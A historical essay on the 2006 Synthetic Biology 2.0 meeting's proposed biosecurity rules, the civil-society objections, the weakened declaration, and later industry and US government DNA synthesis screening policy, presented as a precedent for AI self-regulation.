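# The 2006 Synthetic Biology 2.0 declaration and its use as a precedent for AI self-regulation

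## What synthetic biologists proposed in the spring of 2006, and why

Synthetic Biology 2.0, or SB2.0, was the second international meeting of a young research field, held at the University of California, Berkeley, from 20 to 22 May 2006. Its organisers planned a vote on the last day on safety and security rules that the researchers would impose on themselves. Some researchers had doubts about the plan, and at least 35 civil-society groups asked the meeting to withdraw it. The result was a weaker declaration. People now cite the episode as a case of self-governance when they argue over whether AI developers can regulate themselves. Self-governance here means that a research community or an industry sets and enforces its own rules, with little or no involvement of the state.

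Synthetic biology is the design and construction of biological parts and systems as a branch of engineering. Earlier genetic engineers mostly moved single genes from one species into another, while synthetic biologists wanted to assemble whole microbial genomes out of standard parts. *The Promise and Perils of Synthetic Biology* (Tucker and Zilinskas, 2006) compares these parts to the transistors and resistors of an electronic circuit. Much of this had yet to be achieved. A public registry at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) held 167 basic parts in April 2006, and the circuits people had built from them were simple, such as a film of bacteria that could record an image like a photographic negative. The field's most persuasive practical example came from Jay Keasling, a chemical engineer at Berkeley, who had put sweet wormwood genes into yeast so that it made the precursor of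 a malaria drug that is otherwise expensive to extract.

### DNA by mail order

Work of this kind depends on DNA synthesis, making DNA from a written sequence instead of copying it from an organism. By 2006 a laboratory could order synthetic DNA online. *Double-Edged DNA*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how a customer types the gene's sequence into a supplier's website, pays by credit card and receives the DNA by express mail. According to Tucker and Zilinskas, the price fell from about $10 per base pair (one letter of the genetic text) in 2000 to $2 at one American supplier by early 2005, and was expected to reach ten cents within another five years.

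The worry was that someone could order the DNA of a dangerous virus without obtaining the virus itself. In 2002 Eckard Wimmer's group at the State University of New York at Stony Brook announced that it had assembled a live, infectious poliovirus from mail-order DNA, using a genome map from the internet. Three years later, scientists at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention rebuilt the 1918 influenza virus. Governments controlled access to dangerous pathogens through laws and physical security, and a buyer who could have the sequence made to order might get round both. The researchers at SB2.0 accepted this, and OpenWetWare's *Declaration of the Second International Meeting on Synthetic Biology* (2006), which followed the conference, called DNA synthesis "a plausible path for circumventing current best practice in biological safety". This is more a problem of biosecurity, the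 prevention of deliberate misuse, than of biosafety, the prevention of accidents, although the 2006 proposals touched on both.

Few people close to the field thought the danger was large. Tucker and Zilinskas, who both worked on weapons control, judged an artificial "super-pathogen" extremely unlikely for the foreseeable future. They pointed out that a biological weapon requires much more than an infectious agent, and they worried mainly about a skilled, disgruntled biologist working alone. Some later evidence also suggests the danger was small. By about 2010 Blue Heron Biotechnology in Washington State, one of the most careful suppliers, had flagged many orders for pathogen genes and, according to Issues in Science and Technology, had not found one customer with malicious intent. The measures proposed in 2006 were therefore a precaution against an unlikely danger, and it was reasonable to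 ask that they cost little.

The obvious measure was to screen DNA orders for hazardous sequences and check who the customers were. Blue Heron at first checked only its customers. After the anthrax letters of 2001, it began to check orders too, using a program called Blackwatch that compared each one with a database of sequences from known pathogens. A close match went to a human expert, who assessed the risk, confirmed the customer's identity and asked what the DNA was for. The company turned some orders away, including one from Saudi Arabia for a gene related to smallpox (Arms Control Wonk, 2005). The researchers openly admitted that the software could miss new hazards, and that it raised so many false alarms that suppliers with many orders found it impractical.

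In 2005, New Scientist asked 16 firms whether they screened the sequences they received, and 12 answered. Five screened every sequence, four screened some and three screened none, according to UPI's *Your bioweapon is in the mail* (2005). "That's not our business," said Bob Xue, a director of one San Francisco firm that ran no checks.

Five of twelve became the widely quoted figure, and the SB2.0 declaration repeats it. It is only a rough guide, because the twelve firms were describing their own practice to a magazine, and the ETC Group, a campaign organisation critical of biotechnology, counted at least 39 companies in the business at the time (*Synthetic Biology*, 2006). It can also be read more favourably, since nine of the twelve checked at least some of their orders. Still, nobody seriously disputed that there was a gap in screening. In June 2006, a few weeks after the conference, a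 Guardian journalist reported that he had ordered a tiny fragment of the smallpox genome to his home address. *Newspaper investigation highlights bioterror fears* (Morton, 2006) recounts that the British firm that took the order had not screened the sequence.

### The example of Asilomar

Biologists had a model for regulating themselves. In the early 1970s they developed recombinant DNA, a technique for cutting DNA from one organism and splicing it into another, and some of them worried about what they might make. Paul Berg of Stanford University later wrote that he and his colleagues had feared turning harmless microbes into human pathogens or agents of cancer; a 2025 essay, *Prologue to the Blog Series “Can We Globally Govern Synthetic Biology”*, quotes him. In 1974 Berg's group publicly asked other biologists to put off certain experiments until the hazards were clearer. In February 1975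 the leaders of the field met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, and replaced the general pause with graded rules. They concluded that most gene transfers carried little risk but that a few, such as putting toxin genes into bacteria, could be dangerous.

The Asilomar scientists' statement became the blueprint for the research guidelines of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. Those guidelines, adopted in 1976, banned the most dangerous experiments, required a risk assessment for others and applied to every project that the NIH paid for. Scientists wrote the first draft, but a government agency enforced it through its large research budget, which matters for any comparison with 2006. The ETC Group objected to the common memory of Asilomar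 as a moratorium, with some justice, since the meeting mainly settled the terms on which research could go ahead. It complained that the result looked responsible and so delayed proper regulation.

Nature's October 2004 editorial, *Futures of artificial life*, took a warmer view of Asilomar, crediting it with winning the public's trust, which was possibly more valuable than the containment rules. It warned that disputes over modified crops and embryo research had since eroded that trust. The editorial was hesitant about a second Asilomar, though people sometimes cite it as a call for one. Synthetic biologists had begun to talk about risk but had no plan for such a meeting, and the editorial conceded that it might in one sense be too soon for one, because the tools were broader than recombinant DNA and the real risks harder to foresee. But it added that perhaps such discussions "can't come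 soon enough", and asked what would happen if somebody announced the first living cell made from scratch before the field had shown the public any concern for the implications. Researchers, it said, would have to do more than talk among themselves.

### Six proposals for a vote

The plan for SB2.0 came from Keasling and Drew Endy, an MIT bioengineer and one of the field's pioneers. Their invitation appeared on *Synthetic Biology:SB2.0/Biosecurity and Biosafety*, a page of OpenWetWare, the wiki where synthetic biologists prepared the conference. In it, they noted that most ideas for making the field safer would need new regulations, laws or treaties, but some would not. Day three of the meeting would therefore offer a chance to "debate, vote and launch community initiatives".

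The list of initiatives came from Berkeley's Goldman School of Public Policy, where Stephen Maurer, a lawyer, and his co-authors Keith Lucas and Starr Terrell spent three months on it and interviewed more than two dozen synthetic biologists. Their white paper, *From Understanding to Action*, appeared in April 2006. The three looked for measures that the community could put into effect by a vote, that had broad support among the interviewees, and that could reduce what Keasling and Endy called the "already-small risks" of the discipline. These conditions ruled out, before drafting began, anything that needed a statute or that the interviewees widely disliked. The interviewees were all insiders, and they were a small group in a field whose conference would draw over 300 people.

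Six proposals passed. Their wording in the executive summary, reproduced in OpenWetWare's *Synthetic Biology:SB2.0/Biosecurity resolutions* (2006), differs slightly from that of the resolutions drafted for the vote, but the substance is clear enough.

The most debated proposal was a boycott. Members of the community would stop doing business with any gene synthesis company that had not adopted "current best-practice screening methods" by 1 January 2007. This would have made the researchers a gatekeeper, able to shut out companies that ignored the rule without government inspections or legislation. The strength of the threat depended on how much of the market the researchers controlled and how willing they were to pay more, or wait longer, for DNA from a company that complied.

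The proposal also committed members to developing better watch-lists of dangerous sequences, and better software to go with them, by the next conference, Synthetic Biology 3.0, planned for Zurich in June 2007. This work fell to the researchers, who faced no penalty for missing the deadline. The two measures were linked because companies could hardly keep up thorough screening with tools that constantly raised false alarms.

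The next proposal was a confidential hotline. Anyone considering an "experiment of concern" was to get independent expert advice first, which the community would provide free of charge. The hotline would also serve outsiders, including "hackers", who had no university, company or NIH safety committee to consult, though nothing would have compelled them to call. The drafters seem to have assumed that an amateur with doubts about an experiment would rather call a sympathetic expert than a government office. That is plausible, but the hotline would not address the risk from people who had no doubts about their experiments.

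The white paper also proposed that members affirm, by formal resolution at SB2.0, an ethical obligation to investigate dangerous behaviour and, if necessary, report it. This was the only proposal that directly addressed researchers' conduct towards one another. The summary named no body to receive reports and no consequence for failing to report, so the resolution would have depended on conscience and reputation.

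Members who noticed a possible biosecurity issue were also to share it with the wider community, and a central clearinghouse would track such issues and help the community respond as the technology changed. Last, members were to agree on research priorities and lobby funding agencies to pay for them, which required little of the researchers beyond the effort of agreeing. The examples were "safe chassis", meaning host organisms designed to be inherently safe, and "bar codes" for engineered DNA.

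Only one of the six proposals, the boycott, carried a sanction, and it applied to suppliers. A synthetic biologist who voted for all six would have taken on some duties and unpaid work, but would have faced no stated penalty for neglecting them.

### The researchers' objections

The organisers sought comments at town hall meetings at Berkeley on 18 April and at MIT on 21 April, and webcast both. They also set up a mailing list and opened the conference wiki to anyone in the community. The written comments on the wiki, many of them from the MIT meeting, were mostly about the boycott, which drew twelve numbered comments. The watch-lists and the hotline drew a handful between them, and the remaining three proposals drew none.

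Several people asked who would have the authority to carry out the proposal. Natalie Kuldell asked how the community would decide what counted as best practice, other than by adopting what companies already did. She also asked "Who speaks for the community?" and how it would enforce its decisions and resolve disputes. Sri Kosuri noted that the proposal had no procedure for when someone failed a screen. These questions mattered because synthetic biology in 2006 had no membership roll and no professional body that could expel anyone, so a vote at the Berkeley meeting would have bound at most the people who raised their hands.

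Others doubted that the community bought enough synthetic DNA for a boycott to work. The wiki includes a question about what fraction of synthesis orders came from the community, under a comment from Laurie Zoloth, a bioethicist who wanted the resolution to list what it would not cover. Nobody answered the question there, though the boycott's success depended on the answer. Pharmaceutical companies and laboratories in other branches of biology also bought synthetic DNA, and a firm could lose every customer at SB2.0 and still do well if those buyers stayed. The same comment included a warning about a false sense of security, because the screening then in use did not cover the shorter strands of DNA that many companies also sold.

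Ken Oye, a political scientist at MIT, asked the drafters in a single line to consider the history of secondary boycotts, in which people put pressure on one party by refusing to deal with another that does business with it. Strictly speaking, the plan was for an ordinary boycott, since the researchers would shun the companies whose conduct they objected to. It would have become a secondary boycott if they had also shunned laboratories that kept buying from those companies. Still, an organised refusal to buy has drawbacks and legal risks, which the executive summary did not address.

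Endy, whose name was on the invitation, seems to have wanted the package to pass with improvements. He called 1 January 2007 an arbitrary date and asked for a path that extended at least to the next conference. He also asked what the watch-lists were meant to detect. When Kristala Jones Prather objected that the hotline would duplicate the NIH's own advisory committee on recombinant DNA, Endy suggested aiming it at people who worked outside institutions with such oversight.

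Andrew Hessel did not think the boycott would work. Companies all over the world sold synthetic DNA, almost nobody regulated the machines that made it, and he expected more suppliers and perhaps cheap desktop devices to follow. He thought the effort would do more good if it went into detecting pathogens in the environment, including natural ones. His argument applies to any control that works through suppliers, voluntary or legal, and gets stronger as the number of suppliers grows. It does not quite show that screening was pointless in 2006, because most people who wanted a whole gene still found it easiest to order one from a company.

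Maurer replied on the same page that the critics had mistaken the purpose. The aim was to close a loophole that gave a few companies a competitive advantage when they skipped procedures most of the industry already followed. Nobody was proposing to design best practices from scratch. He argued that the industry had thought about the problem far more than the average synthetic biologist and would probably ignore any call to start again. He said that anyone who wanted a fuller definition of best practice should find out what most companies did, and that requests for something better belonged under the proposal on watch-lists.

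This is a good answer to the charge of overreach, and it explains why a boycott might have been enough: if most firms already bear a cost, they have their own reasons to want the others to bear it too. It works less well as a definition, because fewer than half of the firms that replied to the New Scientist survey checked every order, so a standard based on what most companies did could have been lower than the one Maurer had in mind. It also did not answer Kuldell's question about authority.

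It also did not explain how anyone would know which companies were cheating. John Cumbers had raised this problem at the MIT meeting, and on 19 May, the day before the conference opened, he posted a scheme on the wiki to address it. Cumbers (2006) wrote in *Perhaps a randomized malicious ordering of genes sent to companies* that without some form of blind testing, the community could shun offenders only on the basis of "gossip or word of mouth". He proposed that a committee with a rotating chair pick companies at random each year, place suspect orders through third parties and publish the results. The companies would know in advance that they might be chosen, and industry and universities would share the costs. Cumbers acknowledged some of the difficulties, including what to do if a careless company filled a dangerous order.

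Hessel replied two days later, on the evening of 21 May, with the conference half over and the vote due the next day. He thought the tests were too infrequent to mean much, and he noted that nobody had agreed on which sequences were suspect. He preferred an open list of worrying sequences that suppliers could load into their systems and update like anti-virus software. He objected mainly on principle. Synthetic biologists should look for risks and reduce them, he argued, but it was not their job to police companies in the United States or anywhere else.

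## The open letter, the conference and the weakened declaration

While synthetic biologists debated on their wiki how a boycott would work, a coalition of outside groups argued that the scientists should not be voting on one. The groups published an open letter on the eve of the conference. Sciences Citoyennes' *An Open Letter from Social Movements and other Civil Society Organizations* (2006) reproduces the text and lists 38 signatories, including Greenpeace International, Friends of the Earth International, the National Farmers Union of Canada, an international union of food workers, and the Sunshine Project, which monitored biological weapons research. Several signatories, such as California for GE Free Agriculture, already campaigned against genetically modified crops.

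Nature's editorial *Policing ourselves* (2006) and New Scientist both reported that 35 groups had signed the open letter. A copy of the coalition's press release in ETC Group's *Noticia sobre "biología sintética"* (2006) also gives 35, but the version on ETC Group's own site, *Global Coalition Sounds the Alarm on Synthetic Biology* (2006), gives 38. Three groups probably signed after the first version had gone out to journalists.

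### Why the groups wanted the vote withdrawn

The critics objected mainly that the researchers meant to adopt rules for a powerful technology "without consulting or involving broader social groups". Sue Mayer, director of GeneWatch UK, said that scientists who created new life forms could not also be "judge and jury". Jim Thomas of the ETC Group added that the researchers worried about "evildoers" and overlooked the chance that their own colleagues would fail to predict or control what they made. His was a fair criticism of the boycott and the watch-lists, which dealt only with people ordering dangerous DNA, but the hotline and the duty to report might have caught some honest mistakes.

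The groups also saw Asilomar differently. They wrote that the 1975 meeting had promoted self-regulation, which pre-empted public debate and kept governments from acting, and that the participants had deliberately left social, economic and ethical questions off the agenda. Their account of the agenda is hard to dispute, but their claim about governments is too strong, because the NIH guidelines soon followed. Asilomar may have prevented legislation, which could have covered private companies as well as NIH grantees, but nobody can show that a law would have come sooner without the meeting.

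The groups could quote one of the field's leaders on whether the new measures would work. The chair of the MIT town hall meeting had said that he did not expect "a significant impact on the misuse of this technology". ETC Group's *Extreme Genetic Engineering* (2007) identifies him as Drew Endy, one of the two people who had invited the field to vote. He may have meant only that the risk was small to begin with. The groups concluded that society needed "strong mandatory measures", but a legal duty to screen would have had some of the same problems, since a customer could still build a gene from short strands that nobody knew how to screen.

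Even perfect screening would not have addressed most of the critics' concerns. The letter briefly lists among them ownership, including intellectual property, and the direction and control of the science and its products. The ETC Group gave the details eight months later. Companies were winning patents on gene fragments and artificial amino acids, and microbes that made rubber might take income from people in poorer countries who made their living producing it. These concerns seem the strongest part of the critics' case. The organisers could have answered a complaint about enforcement by improving the proposals, but no screening rule would have settled who should own the results, and synthetic biologists had no special claim to decide that.

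The groups' last argument was that science had grown closer to business since 1975, so the plan "can appear as an industry saying that it should only police itself". Some synthetic biologists did have business ties. The ETC Group listed Jay Keasling as the founder of Amyris Biotechnologies, which engineered microbes to make drugs and fuels, and named both Keasling and Endy among the founders of Codon Devices, which built synthetic DNA. It is less clear whether these ties gave them a reason to support or oppose the plan, since the boycott would have burdened careless DNA suppliers and, on Maurer's argument, helped those that already screened.

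Instead of the vote, the groups wanted "a wider inclusive dialogue" at local, national and global levels, which social movements and marginalised peoples would help to design. They also wanted binding rules in line with the precautionary principle, the idea that society should restrict a possibly dangerous technology before anyone has proved the harm. They named no law, agency or date. By January 2007 the ETC Group was making a more specific demand, to ban the environmental release of organisms with DNA built from scratch until wide debate had taken place and strong governance existed.

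### The case for not waiting

Keasling and Endy had never claimed that voluntary measures were enough, as their invitation made plain. They argued mainly that such measures could start sooner. The people who drafted the declaration after the conference complained of "several years of ad hoc encouragement and inquiries to different government agencies", after which some companies still did not check their orders. A boycott could start in seven months. If the researchers withdrew it, as the letter asked, careless suppliers would carry on as before while a worldwide dialogue was being set up. The groups partly accepted this argument, calling it "understandable" that scientists should look for best practices where effective regulation was missing.

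The disagreement was therefore about whether a voluntary rule makes a law less likely. The groups thought it did, and they had some evidence that researchers wanted this outcome. Nature reported from the conference that the researchers hoped self-regulation would "stave off attempts to set controls or limits on the field", as quoted in UCSF's *Scientists Ponder Human Impacts of Synthetic Biology*. Later that year Keasling told *Discover* that regulating the industry would mean losing cheap antimalarial drugs, among other things. Someone can fear clumsy legislation and still want screening to work, but a field that hopes to avoid government regulation has a reason to stop at measures that look sufficient.

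The organisers' plans for the vote had shifted during the spring. In April they announced on OpenWetWare that the community had three weeks to decide whether any of the proposals "deserves a full debate and vote at SB2.0". By mid-May Endy sounded much surer. He told a Guardian journalist by email that academics and companies would spend 22 May working to "finalize the community-wide implementation" of a scheme for screening DNA sequences before they reached commercial synthesisers (Randerson and Endy, 2006).

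### Three days in Berkeley

The first two days were for scientific talks on energy, chemistry, health, materials and basic techniques, according to OpenWetWare's *Synthetic Biology:Synthetic Biology 2.0*. David Baltimore, an organiser of Asilomar, gave the keynote. Craig Venter, the genome entrepreneur, described his attempt to rebuild a microbe's genome in a form that would be easier to manipulate. cis-action's *Synthetic Biology 2.0* (2006), which an attendee blogged from the hall, notes Venter's view that "designer viruses" were more than a decade away.

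cis-action's *DNA Synthesis Panel* (2006), the same blogger's notes on a session with DNA suppliers, records that the market had doubled in a year. Its customers were split almost equally among large drug companies, academic and research institutions, and a third group whose name the note-taker missed. If these figures are roughly right, they partly answer the question left open on the wiki, because academic laboratories together accounted for only about a third of demand, and synthetic biologists were only some of them. A boycott would therefore probably not have ruined a supplier, though it might have embarrassed one.

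The organisers set aside the third day for four subjects: biosecurity and risk, public understanding, ownership and sharing, and the organisation of the community. They expected every attendee to take part, according to OpenWetWare's *Synthetic Biology:SB2.0/Day 3*. So the critics' complaint about narrowness applies better to the resolutions than to the conference, whose programme at least included ownership.

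A press report written during the meeting, which survives in C-Lab's *The Makings of a Bioweapon?* (2006), describes participants starting to work out a "community declaration", with screening by DNA companies as the main early concern. New Scientist wrote that the researchers pledged to develop better screening tools but "decided against adopting a controversial code of conduct". The Lifeboat Foundation's *Stephen M. Maurer, J.D*, a profile of the white paper's lead author, quotes the passage. According to the magazine's headline, synthetic biologists "reject" the guidelines, which suggests that they voted them down.

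But neither account mentions a ballot, and nor does the declaration, although its drafters would have had good reason to cite a vote in their favour. The organisers most likely let the participants draft a common text instead of voting on the six resolutions. It is unclear who made that choice, or when.

Accounts also conflict over who attended. The ETC Group wrote that no civil-society representatives were there, because the organisers turned away those who tried to register, citing "limited space". The declaration's list of those present ends with members of "the press and for-public-benefit organizations". Both statements could be true, since the drafters named no such organisation and their phrase could cover a charitable foundation or a non-profit research institute. The ETC Group was a party to the dispute, but its claim is more specific than the drafters' phrase. If the organisers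 did turn critics away, even for lack of space, they made the letter's complaint about consultation more convincing.

### From six proposals to four resolutions

A week after the conference, on 29 May, the drafters posted a "revised public draft" with four resolutions. The table compares it with the white paper's proposals, as worded in the executive summary on OpenWetWare.

| White paper, April 2006 | Draft declaration, 29 May 2006 |
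|---|---|
| Members stop doing business with gene synthesis companies that do not follow best-practice screening by 1 January 2007 | Support for screening by all commercial DNA synthesis companies; "individuals and organizations" encouraged to avoid those that do not check orders systematically; no date |
| Members prepare better watch-lists and software in time for the 2007 conference | An open working group develops better software, expected to be free; work to start by August 2006, with a public progress report by the 2007 conference; no mention of watch-lists |
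| Confidential hotline for advice on "experiments of concern" | Absent |
| Ethical duty to investigate and, if necessary, report dangerous behaviour | Absent |
| Clearinghouse to track biosafety and biosecurity issues | Absent |
| Agreed research priorities, such as safe host organisms and DNA bar codes | Absent; general support for discussions aimed at "creative solutions" |
| No equivalent | Support for discussions of "biological security and biological justice" |
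| Self-governance as the basis of the whole plan | Self-governance as one option to discuss "with all stakeholders" and put before policymakers |

The drafters acknowledged how little of the white paper they had kept. An endnote in the declaration on OpenWetWare describes the resolution on screening as consistent with the white paper's "first and second options" but does not link it to the other four.

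The declaration weakened the boycott by dropping its deadline and encouraging people to avoid a company instead of telling members to stop buying from it. The new wording was firmer in one respect. During discussion of the proposal in April, someone had marked the idea of checking customers, as well as sequences, as disputed, but the declaration still asks companies for "customer and order validation". It also gives buyers a simpler test, whether a company systematically checks its orders, in place of a best practice that nobody had managed to define.

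Other parts were vaguer. On 1 June a commenter signing as RS asked on OpenWetWare's *Talk:Synthetic Biology/SB2Declaration* (2006) what "biological justice" meant. RS also asked whether the companies in the second resolution included those that sold only short strands of DNA, and guessed from the conference discussions that they did not. Excluding those companies would have left open the gap that Laurie Zoloth had warned about in April. RS also noted that the resolutions did not address several concerns from the MIT town hall, and wondered whether the promises of further discussion were meant to make up for this.

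It was the only comment on that page. The drafters had invited comments online or by email to Endy until 7 June, and promised a final version afterwards. According to an endnote, "we" in the resolutions means the signatories, and the conferees could sign once the revisions were complete. There is no sign that this happened. The wiki still shows the draft of 29 May, and MIT's archive, which the drafters had chosen for the permanent reference copy, lists the document as *Public Draft of the Declaration of the Second International Meeting* (2006), by "Conferees, SB2.0". The ETC Group did refer to "a final declaration" released several weeks after the meeting, but the resolution it quoted matches the draft almost word for word. A final text probably never appeared. If so, the "we" in the resolutions refers to nobody, and people who call the declaration an agreement among synthetic biologists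 overstate its standing.

### Why the text was weaker

The simplest explanation is that the critics won. BioEdge's *Engineers of Synthetic Life Search for Guidelines*, a news item from the week after the conference, reported that scientists had "yielded to public pressure and deferred" the code. A year later, ETC Group's *The G(e)nomes of Zurich* (2007) described the plans as "quietly dropped" after the groups signed their letter. Both accounts rely on the order of events, since the code was shelved within days of the letter's release.

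The boycott was in trouble well before that. Researchers had been asking since April who could speak for the community and how anyone would enforce its decisions. Only a handful of people came to the Berkeley town hall, and the livelier one at MIT ended inconclusively, according to the ETC Group. The group says the proposals were also criticized inside the conference, "though for different reasons", and cites New Scientist's explanation that delegates weakened the boycott because they did not want to hobble the gene synthesis industry. The ETC Group had good reason to credit the letter with the result, which makes its report of another cause more credible.

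That cause is plausible. The researchers depended on their suppliers and wanted DNA to become cheaper and faster to get, while thorough screening would have made it slower and more expensive. At the suppliers' session, Endy complained that a wait of four to eight weeks was already impractical. But concern for the industry can't fully explain the weakening, because the hotline and the duty to report would have cost the suppliers nothing, and both disappeared.

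Doubts about authority explain more of the weakening. A resolution that only encourages people to avoid certain companies does not need a referee, a procedure for disputes or anyone to speak for the field. A duty on "members" to report one another makes little sense in a community that has no membership. This explanation is an inference from what the drafters left out, because no one on the wiki had objected to the duty to report or the clearinghouse. It is also possible that the drafters ran out of time on a day with three other subjects, and kept the item that most people cared about.

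The open letter probably had more influence on what the drafters added. The last two resolutions had no counterpart in the white paper, and their references to "inclusive governance options" and "all stakeholders" are close to the groups' language. More tellingly, the endnote for the resolution on biological justice cites a National Academies report on biotechnology and terrorism and *Redesigning Life*, a book by Brian Tokar and others on the worldwide challenge to genetic engineering. Tokar's organisation, the Institute for Social Ecology, had signed the open letter, so at least one drafter evidently took the critics seriously enough to cite one of them. The change closest to what the critics had asked for was the demotion of self-governance to one option among several.

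Keasling and Endy's announced plan to vote on rules and launch them on the spot failed. But the drafters kept the aim of getting DNA companies to screen, with a working group and a timetable for the software, so the common claim that the whole attempt at self-governance failed is too strong. Stephen Maurer had more cause than most to call it a failure, but five years later the subtitle of Maurer (2011), *End of the Beginning or Beginning of the End?*, refers to the field's "Stalled Security Agenda" and the prospects for restarting it. The critics did not get the broad public dialogue they had asked for in place of the vote either, and the ETC Group complained about its absence in June 2007.

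## What became of the 2006 aims, 2006 to 2026

There is no sign that the declaration's working group on screening software met either of its deadlines, which were to start in August 2006 and to report publicly by the Zurich conference in June 2007. The nearest thing to a report was *DNA Synthesis and Biological Security*, a plan for overseeing the industry that Hans Bügl and colleagues published in Nature Biotechnology the month of the conference. Drew Endy was a co-author, but many of the others worked for DNA suppliers.

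Free software roughly matching what the drafters had promised arrived well over a decade late. Tessa Alexanian spent the last few years building an open-source screening tool and persuading suppliers around the world to use it, according to *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026).

The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation paid for a study of what governments and others might do. The report, *Synthetic Genomics: Options for Governance*, came out in October 2007 and made no recommendations. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), it set out options for DNA companies, for owners of benchtop synthesizers (machines that make DNA inside a laboratory), and for users and their institutions. For example, a government could require companies to use approved screening software, or require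 an institution's officials to vouch for anyone who placed an order.

In December 2006 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity urged the US government to mandate common screening standards and to make research funding conditional on using suppliers that met them. The White House convened an interagency working group, which chose voluntary guidelines instead. According to Issues in Science and Technology, officials worried that binding rules would hamper research and put American suppliers at a disadvantage to foreign ones, and they thought the technology was changing too fast for fixed rules. The government did not act on the funding recommendation until 2024. Critics in 2006 had warned that voluntary measures would delay binding ones. Binding measures were slow to come, but the officials' reasons had little to do with what researchers had promised in Berkeley.

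### The companies write their own codes

The suppliers began to organise within weeks of SB2.0. In the summer of 2006, seven of them formed the International Consortium for Polynucleotide Synthesis, including Codon Devices, which Keasling and Endy had helped to found. By October 2007 the consortium and the FBI had set up a way for companies to report suspicious orders. But the consortium ran on volunteer labour and gradually became inactive.

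Five German companies founded a second group, the International Association Synthetic Biology (IASB), in April 2007. It circulated a draft code of conduct in 2008 and finished it in November 2009, with help from Stephen Maurer. Under the code, a supplier must check every order for a synthetic gene and have an expert assess any link to a pathogen. If the expert confirms a risk, the supplier may fill the order only for a legitimate customer who can show a benevolent purpose, according to Bionity's *IASB Finalizes Code of Conduct for Gene Synthesis* (2009). The Progress Educational Trust adds that suppliers should keep records for at least eight years. The association and Maurer's school at Berkeley also announced a shared database of the genes that make microbes harmful, so that companies would not have to investigate the same sequence repeatedly. The white paper had proposed that researchers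 prepare a similar watch-list.

Lok reported from the final meeting, in *Gene-makers put forward security standards*, that few companies outside the association were ready to sign. The industry had spent the summer arguing over whether screening needed human experts. DNA2.0 and GeneArt, the two largest suppliers, had proposed replacing them with an automatic comparison against a list. This would have been faster and cheaper but caught less, and other companies resisted until the two firms backed down in September.

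Two weeks after the IASB finished its code, DNA2.0 and GeneArt joined Blue Heron, Integrated DNA Technologies and GenScript in founding the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), with its own screening protocol. The five firms held more than 80 per cent of the world market for synthetic genes.

The two codes hardly differed in substance, much as John Mulligan of Blue Heron had predicted when he told Lok that the firms might sign different documents but that "it's going to come to the same thing". The IGSC's members also agreed to check every order, have an expert review any worrying match and keep records for eight years. The quarrel was mostly about control. The IASB had let any interested firm take part in the drafting, while the IGSC's founders wrote their protocol in secret and gave only members a say in later changes. Blue Heron and GeneArt also disliked the IASB's plan to leave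 technical details to an expert group that did not answer to the companies.

This is probably the best evidence for self-governance in this history, because the two firms that had wanted a cheap method committed to a more thorough one though no law required it. It is also a good example of what the open letter had complained about, whereas synthetic biologists had at least posted their draft resolutions on a public wiki.

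The government's guidance was less demanding. A draft of November 2009 recommended a method called Best Match, which flags an order only if its sequence most closely matches something on the Select Agent list, the official list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. At a workshop in January 2010, critics called the method weaker than either industry code because it overlooked dangerous organisms that were not on the list. They had a point, since the draft acknowledged that unlisted sequences might pose a threat. One participant feared that companies that favoured cheap screening would adopt the official method and force their competitors to follow. The final guidance, issued in October 2010, was still voluntary and still relied on Best Match, so the criticism largely applies to it too. But the big suppliers do not seem to have switched to the official method, since they kept their own protocol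 and updated it in 2017.

### Why companies agreed where a conference had not

Part of the answer is that a handful of signatures covered most of the trade, because around 2010 some 50 companies made gene-length DNA and five of them dominated the market. A company also has someone with the authority to sign for it, while a research field has no good answer to Natalie Kuldell's 2006 question about who speaks for the community.

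Another part is that large drug companies were major customers, and one of them, AstraZeneca, came to require its DNA suppliers to follow the screening guidelines. Maurer's account of when private rules hold depends on this kind of pressure. If a few large customers insist on screening, a supplier that skips it saves a little on each order but loses the accounts it most needs, so it complies, and so do its competitors. He observed that a standard is not really voluntary once companies have to follow it to compete. He expected the contest between rival codes to be settled in a similar way, and told Lok that "the war will be over" if enough companies joined one.

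On this account, a private rule works only if customers whose business the suppliers need care about the rule. The boycott proposed in 2006 relied on the same pressure, but synthetic biologists bought too little DNA for it to work.

Fear of regulation also mattered. In 2004 Congress had made it a crime to synthesize the smallpox virus without permission, with prison terms of 25 years to life. The law defined the virus so broadly that it arguably covered the harmless relative used as a vaccine, and suppliers worried that filling an ordinary order might make them party to a serious felony. The founders of the 2006 consortium wanted to prevent more laws like that one. But according to Epstein and colleagues, the founders also lobbied for clear and sensible regulation, and wanted it in place before anything went wrong. At SB2.0, by contrast, Nature had reported a hope of staving off controls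 altogether.

Ken Oye, who had questioned the boycott in 2006, gives more weight to embarrassment in *Proactive and Adaptive Governance of Emerging Risks* (2012). He argues that the industry acted because of the Guardian's story about mail-order smallpox DNA. The newspaper had also approached Randy Rettberg, who ran a student competition in synthetic biology and was suspicious of the request. Oye suggests that if Rettberg had reported the journalists to the FBI, the story would have had little impact and the companies would probably have done nothing. That seems too strong, since Blue Heron had been checking orders for years and the smallpox law already gave suppliers a reason to organise. But the story did show every supplier that one careless sale could damage the industry's reputation.

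The economics have since become less favourable to screening. A 2010 article in Issues in Science and Technology argued that screening was so cheap that no company could gain an advantage by skipping it. But the price of DNA kept falling while the cost of an expert's time did not, and Epstein and colleagues note that thin margins left little money for human review. By 2026 the White House was complaining in the preamble to a new policy that responsible firms had to compete with firms that skipped the safeguards. Maurer's mechanism can still keep the large suppliers screening, but it has little effect on a company whose customers never ask about it.

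### From advice to a condition of funding

The US government first tied research funding to screening in April 2024, when the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024). The framework followed from President Biden's executive order on artificial intelligence and required scientists with federal life-science grants to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened. The rules were to take effect in April 2025 and become stricter in October 2026, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* (2026).

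On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered a replacement for the 2024 framework for nucleic acid synthesis screening within 90 days. In a notice on its website, ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the health department told researchers to wait for the new version. The deadline passed in August. In May 2026 *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* still described the American guidelines as voluntary.

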